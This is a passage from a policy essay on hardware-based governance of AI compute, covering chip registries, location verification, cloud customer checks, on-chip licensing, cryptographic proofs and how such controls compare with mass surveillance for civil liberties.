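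Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The scale has four levels:

- *Currently deployable*: a functional prototype or a working system exists.
- *Near-term*: engineers have work to do, but it needs no fundamental research.
- *Requires R&D*: the idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- *Speculative*: there is only a concept, with no clear way to build it.

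Where published sources disagree about a mechanism, Ansari uses the more cautious rating. The ratings in italics in this table come from that scale.

| Control | What it records | Who sees the record | Is the content of the work visible? | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales licences and registries | Buyers, owners, quantities | Seller and government | No | In force for exports |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chip company, and government in an audit | No | Nvidia is introducing them for some customers |
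| Customer checks | Identity, ownership, stated purpose | Cloud company, and partly its chip supplier and the government | No | *Near-term* |
| Chip-hour counting | Amount of computing per customer | Cloud company | No | *Currently deployable* |
| Workload classification | Power use, network traffic, chip activity | Cloud company | No, but the result is a guess about it | *Currently deployable* where customers cooperate |
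| On-chip metering and licences | Number of operations | Regulator or licence issuer | Depends on the design | *Requires R&D* |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the user kept a stated rule | Whoever checks the proof | No | Among the least mature |

### Who owns the chips

An exporter applying for a licence to sell controlled chips abroad tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, who the buyer is and where the chips are going. A registry would keep that information up to date as chips change hands.

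For example, the monthly reports that the United States introduced in November 2026 cover certain sales of advanced chips, but not what anyone computes. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the product and its performance, the quantity and the date.

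Records like these may name only a few dozen companies even when they cover close to a million chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records in which the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. It also cites a newspaper investigation that found about two dozen Chinese companies had been approved to buy or assemble one of those chips, Nvidia's H200.

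Those companies might still prefer to stay off the list. In November, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made the licensing records public, showing that the department had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. A competitor would find that useful. A registry mostly puts commercial privacy at risk, but that still matters, and a promise that only officials will see the data may be broken during a political scandal.

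The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would permit a fuller registry. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered on 28 June 2026, would allow the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of each exported AI chip's location and current end-user. The Secretary could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chip. The power does not extend to chips inside the United States. For a chip in a cloud data centre, the registry would name only the cloud company if that company counts as the end-user, but it would list the company's customers if everyone who rents time on the chip counts.

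All this would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would need ten extra full-time officials and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That estimate leaves out most of what companies would spend on the security measures. Bostrom's Panopticon, which would do a very different job, would cost about $12 million every six minutes at his suggested price.

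### Where the chips are

A location check estimates how far a chip is from a server whose position is known. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay sets a limit on the distance. Suppose that the round trip takes 10 milliseconds (an illustrative figure) and that the signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second:

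distance ≤ ½ × 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s = 1,000 km

We halve the result because the signal travels there and back. The real distance is nearly always shorter, since cables do not run in straight lines and the equipment at both ends adds delay. If the equipment accounts for 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km.

A check that places a chip within 1,000 km of a server is very imprecise, because a circle of that radius covers 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. That may be good enough for export control. A chip within 1,000 km of a server in Singapore might be in Malaysia or on Sumatra, but it cannot be in mainland China. Checks from several servers would narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

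A phone's location reveals a lot about its owner, because the phone goes wherever the owner goes. A data-centre chip sits among thousands of others, so its location identifies a building. The loss of privacy therefore depends on which chips the rule covers. Huizenga's text does not require security mechanisms for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, which leaves out phones and ordinary laptops.

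Chip owners might want these checks. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that a company could use the checks to show cheaply that it still has its chips. If a government trusted that evidence, it might let exporters keep selling to a country that smugglers operate through, instead of restricting sales to everyone there.

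People have disagreed about whether location checks are ready for use, and the companies that would have to install them have an interest in the answer. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

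Within weeks, Nvidia announced such a system. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard in early December that the company would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) to adopt software called Fleet Intelligence, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. Nvidia set this condition for only some of its customers, so it does not cover every Nvidia chip abroad. The announcement makes it hard to argue that location tracking is infeasible, but it is not evidence that the software works against smugglers.

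### Does the Chip Security Act require location tracking?

News reports disagree about whether the Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a press release from the House committee on China, reports that the bill mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a light version that does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown.

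On the text of June 2026, the Korean report is right. Huizenga's version would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted them. Several things qualify as a mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
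- location checks by timed signals.

The Commerce Department would choose the measures, and could choose different ones for different regions and companies. The Congressional Budget Office reads the committee's March text the same way, and lists audits, legal statements and trackers as options. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

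Part of the confusion probably comes from an earlier draft. The text that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025 called for a mechanism "that permits location verification", but the main requirement in the later version omits that phrase.

Huizenga's text also lists actions that it must not be interpreted as directing the Secretary to take. These include requiring a kill switch, geofencing (which would make a chip stop working outside an approved area), or a location mechanism that involves physical changes to the hardware, and applying the section to chips in the United States. The Act itself would not order these measures, but it would not ban them either, and another clause preserves whatever enforcement powers the department already has under other laws.

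As of early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law, but Congress was considering it as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the defence bill that the full House had passed by mid-October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, leaders of both chambers agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the combined bill with minimal changes, and the last senator whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December. Eastland writes that the Act would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which again leaves open which of the two would be used. Congress had neither published nor passed the combined bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If it does so again and keeps the June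 timetable, the department will have a year to make the final rule.

### Who rents the chips

Because so many users rent chips, a registry of owners also needs customer checks. Ansari compares these to the identity checks that banks carry out. The cloud company establishes who the customer is, who ultimately owns or controls it, who its key personnel are and what it says it wants the chips for. This is the first step that collects individuals' names. For a large corporation, those are the names of a few directors and shareholders, but for a one-person start-up, the person named is the user.

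The company can combine this with a count of chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. According to Ansari's summary, Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold. The companies would not look at the customer's data or code.

This takes very little information. The chip from the earlier example performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is about 6.9 million chip-hours. A customer with 10,000 chips uses 240,000 chip-hours a day, so it would trigger a warning set at half the threshold after about two weeks and reach the threshold itself after 29 days. A student who rents eight chips for a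 weekend uses 384 chip-hours, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the threshold, and would not come to anyone's attention. The cloud company already knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it needs this information for billing.

Ansari therefore rates billing records as currently deployable, but customer checks only as near-term. Checking an identity is technically easy, but companies have to coordinate. If a customer splits its work evenly among three providers, each sees only a third of the total, which is too little to trigger the halfway warning. Pooling the records could solve this, but a central body would then know how much computing every customer rents from all providers, which is considerably more than any one provider knows today.

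Chip-hours also do not distinguish training from inference. A company that uses 10,000 chips to answer questions from the public has the same total as one that uses 10,000 chips to train a model.

### The remote-access rule

The United States now has a customer check in force, though for a different purpose. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced AI chips under US export restrictions could still rent them in data centres elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim final rule (a rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it) to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote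 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to prevent companies from using remote computing to circumvent the restrictions on shipping chips.

The rule requires a licence for anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to certain data centres outside the United States. It covers data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or any other country under a US arms embargo. "Knowingly" includes being aware of a high probability that a data centre is covered.

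The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the maximum number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of them would exceed the limit. That limit is low, because 758 chips would need about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model at the speed assumed in the earlier example. Data centres that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by renting from several sites.

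A company that sells chips to a data centre has to know something about the data centre's customers. The data centre checks whether companies or people in the listed countries own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. The seller has to obtain "sufficient information" about these checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre will not or cannot supply that information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt first.

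A data centre has to ask all its customers who owns them to find the ones with Chinese owners. A Malaysian start-up with no connection to China may therefore have to disclose its shareholders to rent chips in Malaysia, and some of that information may reach an American manufacturer and the American government. How much reaches them will depend on how cautiously companies interpret "sufficient".

The rule does not require anyone to look at what customers compute, with one partial exception. A data centre can provide computing power to the restricted customers without a licence if they use it exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. Using this exemption requires a filing with BIS. Whether the data centre needs a licence then depends on what the computing is for as well as who the customer is, so the data centre needs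 some basis for believing what the customer has told it.

It is less certain whether BIS had the authority to make the rule. The bureau had advised that selling computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant policy shift and notes that BIS had earlier supported a separate bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now also says that a 2023 rule already prohibited much of this business. Existing data centres that serve the restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

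The rule leaves a gap as a control on AI catastrophe, because it covers customers by nationality and does not reach data centres in the United States. An American or Japanese company could rent 100,000 chips and train something dangerous without coming under it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also formally abolished an earlier control, never enforced, on exporting the weights of certain AI models. BIS designed the rule to keep computing power from rivals, and it is useful here mainly as evidence that a government can make customer checks a condition of selling chips worldwide.

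### What kind of work the chips are doing

A regulator that wants to know whether a customer is training a large model can first look at electricity use. Training draws high, steady power, and utilities already meter every data centre. Ansari rates this method as currently deployable for rough detection and cites BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022 whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. In a 100-megawatt data centre, that would be 0.15 per cent of the load, too little for anyone to notice from outside.

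Power use does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, either, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would give false alarms. Some governments may still want the data. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

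Workload classification uses more detailed measurements from inside the data centre. The cloud company records how much power a group of machines draws, how much data they exchange, how busy the chips' processing units are and how heavily they use their memory. A machine-learning program trained on many labelled examples then estimates whether a job is AI training. The program never reads the data or the code. This is similar to inferring from a household's electricity meter when people get up and cook, which the residents might object to even though no one has looked inside their home.

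Ansari reports that such programs have reached 95 per cent accuracy at identifying AI training across ten types of model. How good that is in practice depends on how rare the jobs in question are, and the arithmetic is the same as for police looking for rare attackers.

Suppose that a cloud company runs a million jobs, of which 1 per cent are training runs that a rule covers. Suppose also that the 95 per cent applies in both directions, so that the program flags 95 per cent of the regulated jobs and correctly passes 95 per cent of the others. All of these inputs are illustrative. (A single accuracy figure does not tell us the two rates separately.)

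| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulated training | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Everything else | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags, about 16 per cent, are right. The other 49,500 concern customers who were doing nothing the rule covers. If one job in a thousand were regulated, instead of one in a hundred, fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be right. For even half of them to be right at the original 1 per cent, the program would have to correctly clear more than 99 per cent of the unregulated jobs.

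After a false flag, somebody either asks the customer to explain or looks at the job. Even if the system itself avoids reading content, its flags can therefore lead to people reading a lot of it, mostly from customers whom the program had misjudged.

A fairly simple improvement is to count chip-hours first. Suppose that only 20,000 of the million jobs are large enough to matter, and that these include all 10,000 regulated ones. If the program looks only at those 20,000 and has the same error rates, it produces 9,500 true flags and 500 false ones, so 95 per cent of its flags are right. It also leaves alone the customers who run the other 980,000 jobs. Because the improvement comes from the size rule, it will shrink if governments later have reason to regulate smaller jobs.

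The calculation is generous to the classifier. The 95 per cent figure is for telling AI training from other work, but a regulator needs to tell regulated training from unregulated training, and a small lawful training run may look much like part of a large one. The figure also comes from a setting where nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Ansari rates classification as currently deployable only among cooperative customers, and as near-term for use against people who want to hide what they are doing, who are the people a government most wants to catch.

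### Meters and licences inside the chip

A regulator could have the chip do the counting instead of relying on a cloud company. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, power and the data it exchanges with other chips. A licence could set a maximum, and the chip would slow down or stop when the counter reached it.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss a version called offline licensing, in which a chip works only if it holds a valid licence. The issuer cryptographically signs each licence, which covers a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature and counts down the operations as it works. When they run out, the owner needs another licence.

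The issuer of the permits learns little about users. At the speed used above, a chip performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days. An owner with monthly permits of that size for 10,000 chips can perform about 10^25 operations a month, the level of the EU threshold. The issuer knows this without seeing any jobs or being connected to the chips. But it can also switch off somebody's computers by declining to renew the permits. Offline licensing collects less information than customer checks do and gives the authorities more power, so the amount of data a control gathers is a poor guide to how much it restricts liberty.

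Designs for on-chip metering differ a good deal in what they could see. Ansari compares three:

1. The simplest adapts the existing counters. It exposes only totals, but Ansari thinks it the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers built those counters for debugging.
2. Another would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks licences and keeps its own allowance. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about half of one per cent of an H100. These also only count.
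3. The last would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it would monitor all the instructions and data going in and out.

The guarantee processor can enforce more complicated rules than a counter can, because it has access to everything. In normal use it might report only "within the limit", but the customer's privacy would depend on the processor's software and on who can change it, whereas a simple counter has no content to reveal. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a related approach, which is to encrypt the connections between chips and limit how many can work together. The regulator would learn which chips form a group, and could prevent very large groups, without learning what data the chips exchange.

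None of this is ready. Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started at the beginning of 2027, that point would come between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Owners can also tamper with their devices, and Ansari argues that the realistic standard is to make tampering evident to inspectors, as in nuclear verification, rather than impossible.

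### Proof that a rule was kept, without showing the data

Ideally a developer could prove that it had obeyed a rule without revealing anything else. Cryptographers can do this for small computations, using what is called a zero-knowledge proof. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of each relevant file, such as the training data and the model. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file, but that nobody can use to reconstruct it. The developer then produces a mathematical proof about those files, for instance that the training run used fewer than 10^26 operations. A regulator can check the proof without seeing the files.

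For large models, the obstacle is that producing a proof of this kind takes vastly more computing than the original calculation. Checking samples takes less. Suppose the developer saves the state of the model at 10,000 points during training, and the inspector repeats a random selection of the stretches in between. If the developer has lied about 1 per cent of the stretches, an inspector who repeats 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one false one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), for 3 per cent of the work of repeating the whole run. The inspector would need the data for those stretches, so to keep it private the check would have to run inside a sealed part of a processor that outputs only "pass" or "fail".

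O'Gara and colleagues envisage reports of this kind on how much computing the developer used, its data and training methods, and how it has deployed the model. Outside auditors might also test a model for dangerous abilities without access to its weights. This would largely answer the objection that a regulator has to choose between knowing too little and seeing too much.

A proof hides everything except the answer to one question, but someone still has to decide which questions the regulator may ask and how many. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item among a million. A government could ask whether a training run exceeded a limit, or use the same technique to ask whether a customer's files included a banned book. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress lawful activity if governments implement them carelessly, and want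 explicit limits on who may obtain information and what they may do with it.

Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, alongside on-chip metering and enforcement built into hardware. Identity checks and billing records are much more readily available. So for the next several years, a government that wants to know what someone has trained on rented chips will have to ask them, guess from power use and network traffic, or have someone look.

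## Does hardware control leave people freer than surveillance would?

Hardware controls such as offline licensing can reveal very little about people and still give somebody a great deal of power over them, so a comparison with surveillance has to cover more than privacy.

At least five other liberties are at stake: free expression and inquiry, property, due process (a fair hearing before the authorities take something away), the ability to disobey an unjust rule, and non-domination. Non-domination means not being subject to another's unchecked power, whether or not they use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who helped revive the idea in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could change his mind at any time and nobody would stop him.

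Hardware control covers too many measures to compare with surveillance as a whole, so this section uses a fairly strict version as its example. Under it, a data-centre operator needs a licence to run more than some large number of AI chips, and the chips stop working when the licence expires.

| Liberty | High-tech Panopticon | Chip licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Records what nearly everyone does, says and types | The issuer learns who holds many chips and how much computing they may do |
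| Expression and inquiry | People may speak, but know that an officer could be listening | Nobody observes speech or reading; the largest models need permission |
| Property | People keep and use what they own | Owners need a permit to run chips they have paid for |
| Due process | Software picks suspects, and a hearing comes later | A company can contest a refusal in court, but its chips may stop in the meantime |
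| Disobedience | Officers can interrupt almost any illegal act | The chip blocks one kind of act |
| Non-domination | Everyone is subject to whoever runs the system | Chip owners are subject to the issuer, and so is anyone who relies on their services |

The Panopticon interferes less with property, because people can keep and use their possessions while being watched. In most other respects, the chip licence leaves people freer because it applies directly to so few of them.

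Non-domination may be an exception. A chip licence requires the authorities to watch only a small number of people, and that number could stay small, which limits the loss of privacy. But the power that comes with the licence grows with the number of people who rely on the chips. If hospitals, banks and employers all use AI services, someone who can switch off the data centres has power over everybody, even without knowing who they are.

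### What a chip licence spares

Preventive policing requires judgements about people, and even a very accurate system would wrongly flag millions of them. Enforcing a limit on training compute doesn't require judging anyone's character. The limit depends only on how much computing power someone uses, so it applies to a well-meaning developer with 100,000 chips but not to someone with a laptop who wants to commit murder.

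Such a limit can also treat everyone equally if it is a flat cap that nobody may exceed. A licence is less impartial because an official decides who deserves one, though the official judges companies, not private citizens. The rules now in force are even less impartial. The American remote-access rule depends on where a customer's parent company is headquartered, so two firms that want to do the same work on the same chips can be treated differently.

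The Panopticon has to observe people's homes and conversations, because they might plan or prepare an attack there, while chip licensing can work without observing either. Scott Alexander emphasises this contrast in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), which defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either country halt them.

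Alexander separates the direct harm of a regulation, such as higher prices, from the indirect harm of enforcing it. Enforcing the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. He sees no reason why more paperwork for chip factories would lead to anything similar, because there are few factories and large companies own them. He guesses that the rules would add a few per cent to the price of chips, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, falling prices would cancel out a 5 per cent increase in about seven weeks.

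He also guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying it is to work under regulation. (His own first estimate was from the 40th to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted thought from the 20th to the 95th, so nobody should lean on these numbers.)

His main comparison is with medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories and pharmacies that handle them must register and allow inspections, and he says hardly anyone else is affected. But he also mentions that pharmacies enter every sale in a database that any doctor in the state can consult, so the system does record patients. As with cold medicine, controls affect the public mainly at the counter, so the comparison supports chip rules that apply close to the factory.

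Alexander is more convincing when he points out that people are already monitored a good deal. After a shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the police, and the company's leaders had decided against it. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no user data. Counting chips wouldn't automatically lead to such a rule, but a government with another way to manage the danger could more easily accept it.

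He concedes that Plan A has a "genuine cost to freedom" because companies could not train new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search computers for the existing ones. But people can run open-weight models without a provider's permission, so the ban would remove one of the few ways individuals can avoid depending on whoever controls the data centres. Plan A would instead make developers publish their research so that anyone with a similar amount of compute could build a comparable model, which would mainly help companies and governments.

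### Making an offence difficult or impossible

The law usually controls behaviour by forbidding something and punishing some of the people who do it anyway. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, calls this "fiat" and contrasts it with "structure", meaning arrangements that make the act less profitable or more troublesome. His example of successful structure is income tax in the United States, where employers withhold tax from wages and banks report interest payments. People comply far better on such income than on income that is neither withheld nor reported.

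Cheng's reasons for preferring structure resemble the case for chip control. A state that relies on punishment to stop a common offence has to catch a large share of the offenders, and the monitoring this takes starts to look like a police state. If it catches only a few, officers choose whom to pursue, which allows arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement. Structure leaves only a small number of determined lawbreakers. The state still needs punishment to deal with them, just as chip control would still need police to catch smugglers.

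He also notes that structure often works without the knowledge of the people it governs, so it can seem incompatible with free will or even totalitarian. Michael Rich took up the extreme case in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013). One of his examples is a sensor that prevents a car from starting if the driver has drunk too much.

An ordinary law against drunk driving is more flexible than a sensor that stops a drunk driver's car from starting. A driver can break the law to get a dying passenger to hospital, then ask a court to excuse her. A prosecutor can drop the case, and a jury can refuse to convict. People can also openly break an unjust law, and their trial gives a court a chance to strike it down. The sensor prevents the offence, so no case ever reaches a prosecutor, jury or court.

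The legal philosopher Roger Brownsword adds a moral objection. In *Code, Control, and Choice* (2005) and later work, he argues that a moral community needs members who could do wrong and choose not to. If technology takes away the option to do wrong, people may behave just as well, but they no longer do so because it is right.

Some of this applies to chips. Suppose that during an epidemic a laboratory needs to train a larger model than its permit allows. Under an ordinary prohibition, it could train the model and defend itself in court afterwards. With a licensed chip, it has to wait for the issuer's approval, and the issuer may be slow or may wrongly refuse. Legislators could require an emergency override, but anyone who can trigger it can also use it to evade the control.

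The moral objection is much weaker here than it is for cars, because hardly anyone builds character by deciding not to train a model on 10,000 chips. The owners are nearly all large organisations with lawyers, and a well-drafted law would let them challenge a refused licence without breaking any rule first. Civil disobedience has mostly involved ordinary acts, such as sitting in a particular seat on a bus. The Panopticon's officers could stop those acts, because they can intervene in anything the law forbids, including things it should not forbid. A government would struggle to use a chip licence against dissidents, because dissent rarely needs thousands of AI chips.

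### General-purpose computers and the Clipper chip

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, objects to the device itself. In his 2011 talk *The Coming War on General Computation*, he argues that nobody knows how to make a computer that runs every program except the ones an authority dislikes. Manufacturers can only make a general-purpose computer with extra software that monitors the owner and refuses certain instructions. To work, that software has to hide from the owner or resist removal, which makes it a kind of spyware.

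This argument applies only partly to a chip that just counts operations. Such a chip doesn't have to recognise forbidden programs, because it stops everything once the owner has used up the allowance. But somebody other than its owner still controls it, which is Doctorow's deepest objection. A counter also can't distinguish a model for cancer research from one for designing pathogens. A government that finds this too crude will want a chip that can detect more about what it runs, such as the guarantee processor, and then the whole argument applies.

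The US government tried to put a chip of this sort into private hands in the 1990s. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had developed to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen to them. It worked as follows:

1. Every chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of the key in two and gave the halves to two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury.
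2. At the start of each call, the chip sent out an extra block of data. This contained the chip's serial number and the key for that call, locked with the chip's own secret key.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, ask the agencies for both halves of the secret key, unlock the key for the call and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around it. The receiving chip checked the extra block only with a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed and then have an encrypted conversation without giving the police a usable key.

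The chip would probably have failed even without this flaw. Its use was voluntary, free encryption software was already available, and foreign customers did not want a telephone that American officials could listen to. Few people outside the government bought one, and by 1996 the administration had moved on to other proposals.

A chip licence is less intrusive than Clipper because it needs no key to anyone's data. It would also be harder to avoid. People who disliked Clipper could download free encryption software instead, but nobody can download a substitute for 10,000 AI chips, and only a few firms make them. Competition from alternatives, which made Clipper fail, is therefore unlikely to undermine a chip licence. That helps enforcement but leaves people with less protection if the licence is a bad one.

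The Clinton administration presented splitting the keys between two agencies as protection against abuse. Both agencies answered to the same president, so the split offered little reassurance to anyone who feared abuse by the executive branch as a whole.

### Power over everyone who needs the chips

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes this fear its main argument against a strict compute regime. The undated essay is by someone who describes himself as an adviser to the US government on AI chip export controls. Advocates of slowing AI down often present the choice as one between a large risk of catastrophe and a cosmically trivial delay, but the essay argues that whether this is true depends on how the slowing is done.

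The essay argues that tight controls over something as important as the world's computing power would give great power to whoever runs them. At a time when democracies are weakening, political leaders are more likely to use that power for their own ends, and AI might let them make their rule permanent. The essay considers it plausible that the result would be worse than no future at all, because it could contain vast suffering.

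The comparison with uranium doesn't reassure the essay's author. A government can ensure that uranium goes only into power stations without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity than the uranium, because they are the general-purpose product. He spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the excessively risky uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

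He is too pessimistic about mild controls. Counting chip-hours above a high threshold picks out very large users and leaves almost everyone else alone. He accepts some export controls and customer checks himself, and says the risks grow as controls get stricter. His technical objection is much stronger against a regime that tries to stop small training runs, because the regulator then has to distinguish between very many ordinary users.

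The essay gives no probabilities, but some simple algebra shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a regime lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *p* and raises the probability of permanent dictatorship by *q*, and that the dictatorship would be *k* times as bad as the catastrophe. The regime reduces expected harm only if

*p* > *k* × *q*

If *p* is 5 percentage points and *q* is 2, the regime is worth having when the two outcomes are equally bad (*k* = 1), but not when dictatorship is three times as bad (*k* = 3). According to the essay, the added risk is probably "significantly greater" than the risk removed. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and people who agree about AI can still disagree about *k*.

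Alexander in effect replies that *q* might be negative. Without controls, he expects one company to win the race to build superintelligent AI and then either merge with its government or fight it. Either way, ordinary people would have little say. Plan A would cap everyone's AI capabilities, raise the cap over time, and share compute among more countries. Its designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

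That forecast depends on governments adopting the whole plan, and Alexander doubts they would. He worries that a less idealistic government could pass the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and drop the parts that spread it. His worry is close to the one in the essay, although he supports the plan.

### A switch that cannot pick favourites

One way to limit this power is to design the control so that it cannot single anyone out. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes such a design in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gives Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of safety through central control, and objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. For AI, he would start with legal liability. If he became convinced that stronger measures were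 needed, he would want a way to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years in an emergency.

Each industrial AI chip would come with a small trusted chip that allows it to keep running only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international institutions, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name any device, so the same three would unlock every chip in the world. Once they were public, anyone could copy them, so the institutions couldn't keep one country's data centres running while stopping another's.

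This deals well with one form of abuse. A politician who controlled the signatures could not shut down an opponent's company and spare a friend's, because the order would stop both. Buterin would leave out consumer hardware, and expects the nuisance of weekly signatures to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. He thinks hardware-level control would also make it difficult to exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of a superintelligence catastrophe.

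But a threat to stop everything is still a threat. Since all three signatures are necessary, any one institution could halt the world's industrial AI, and those that depended on it least could make the most of that. The design also allows accidents. If each institution fails to sign one week in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year is

1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 0.14

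or about one in seven. Requiring only two signatures out of three would reduce this to about one in 6,400, and no institution could then stop everything alone. The cost is that two institutions could also keep the chips running against the wishes of the third, which might be the one with no military ties.

The rule of treating everyone alike would also prevent a lot of legitimate enforcement. If one company starts a dangerous training run, the signatories can stop it only by also stopping the same kind of chip in every hospital and bank that uses it. The pause is therefore suited to emergencies and can't replace routine licensing. It also doesn't control who gets the chips, so a government could still favour its friends through sales licences. A powerful state might also order chips without the extra component and keep inspectors away from them, which would defeat the random checks Buterin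 relies on to catch this.

Sastry and colleagues take a more conventional approach, with safeguards for controls that do treat people differently. They would:

- leave out small-scale AI computing and hardware that isn't for AI;
- use methods that protect privacy;
- restrict advance controls to dangers serious enough to justify them;
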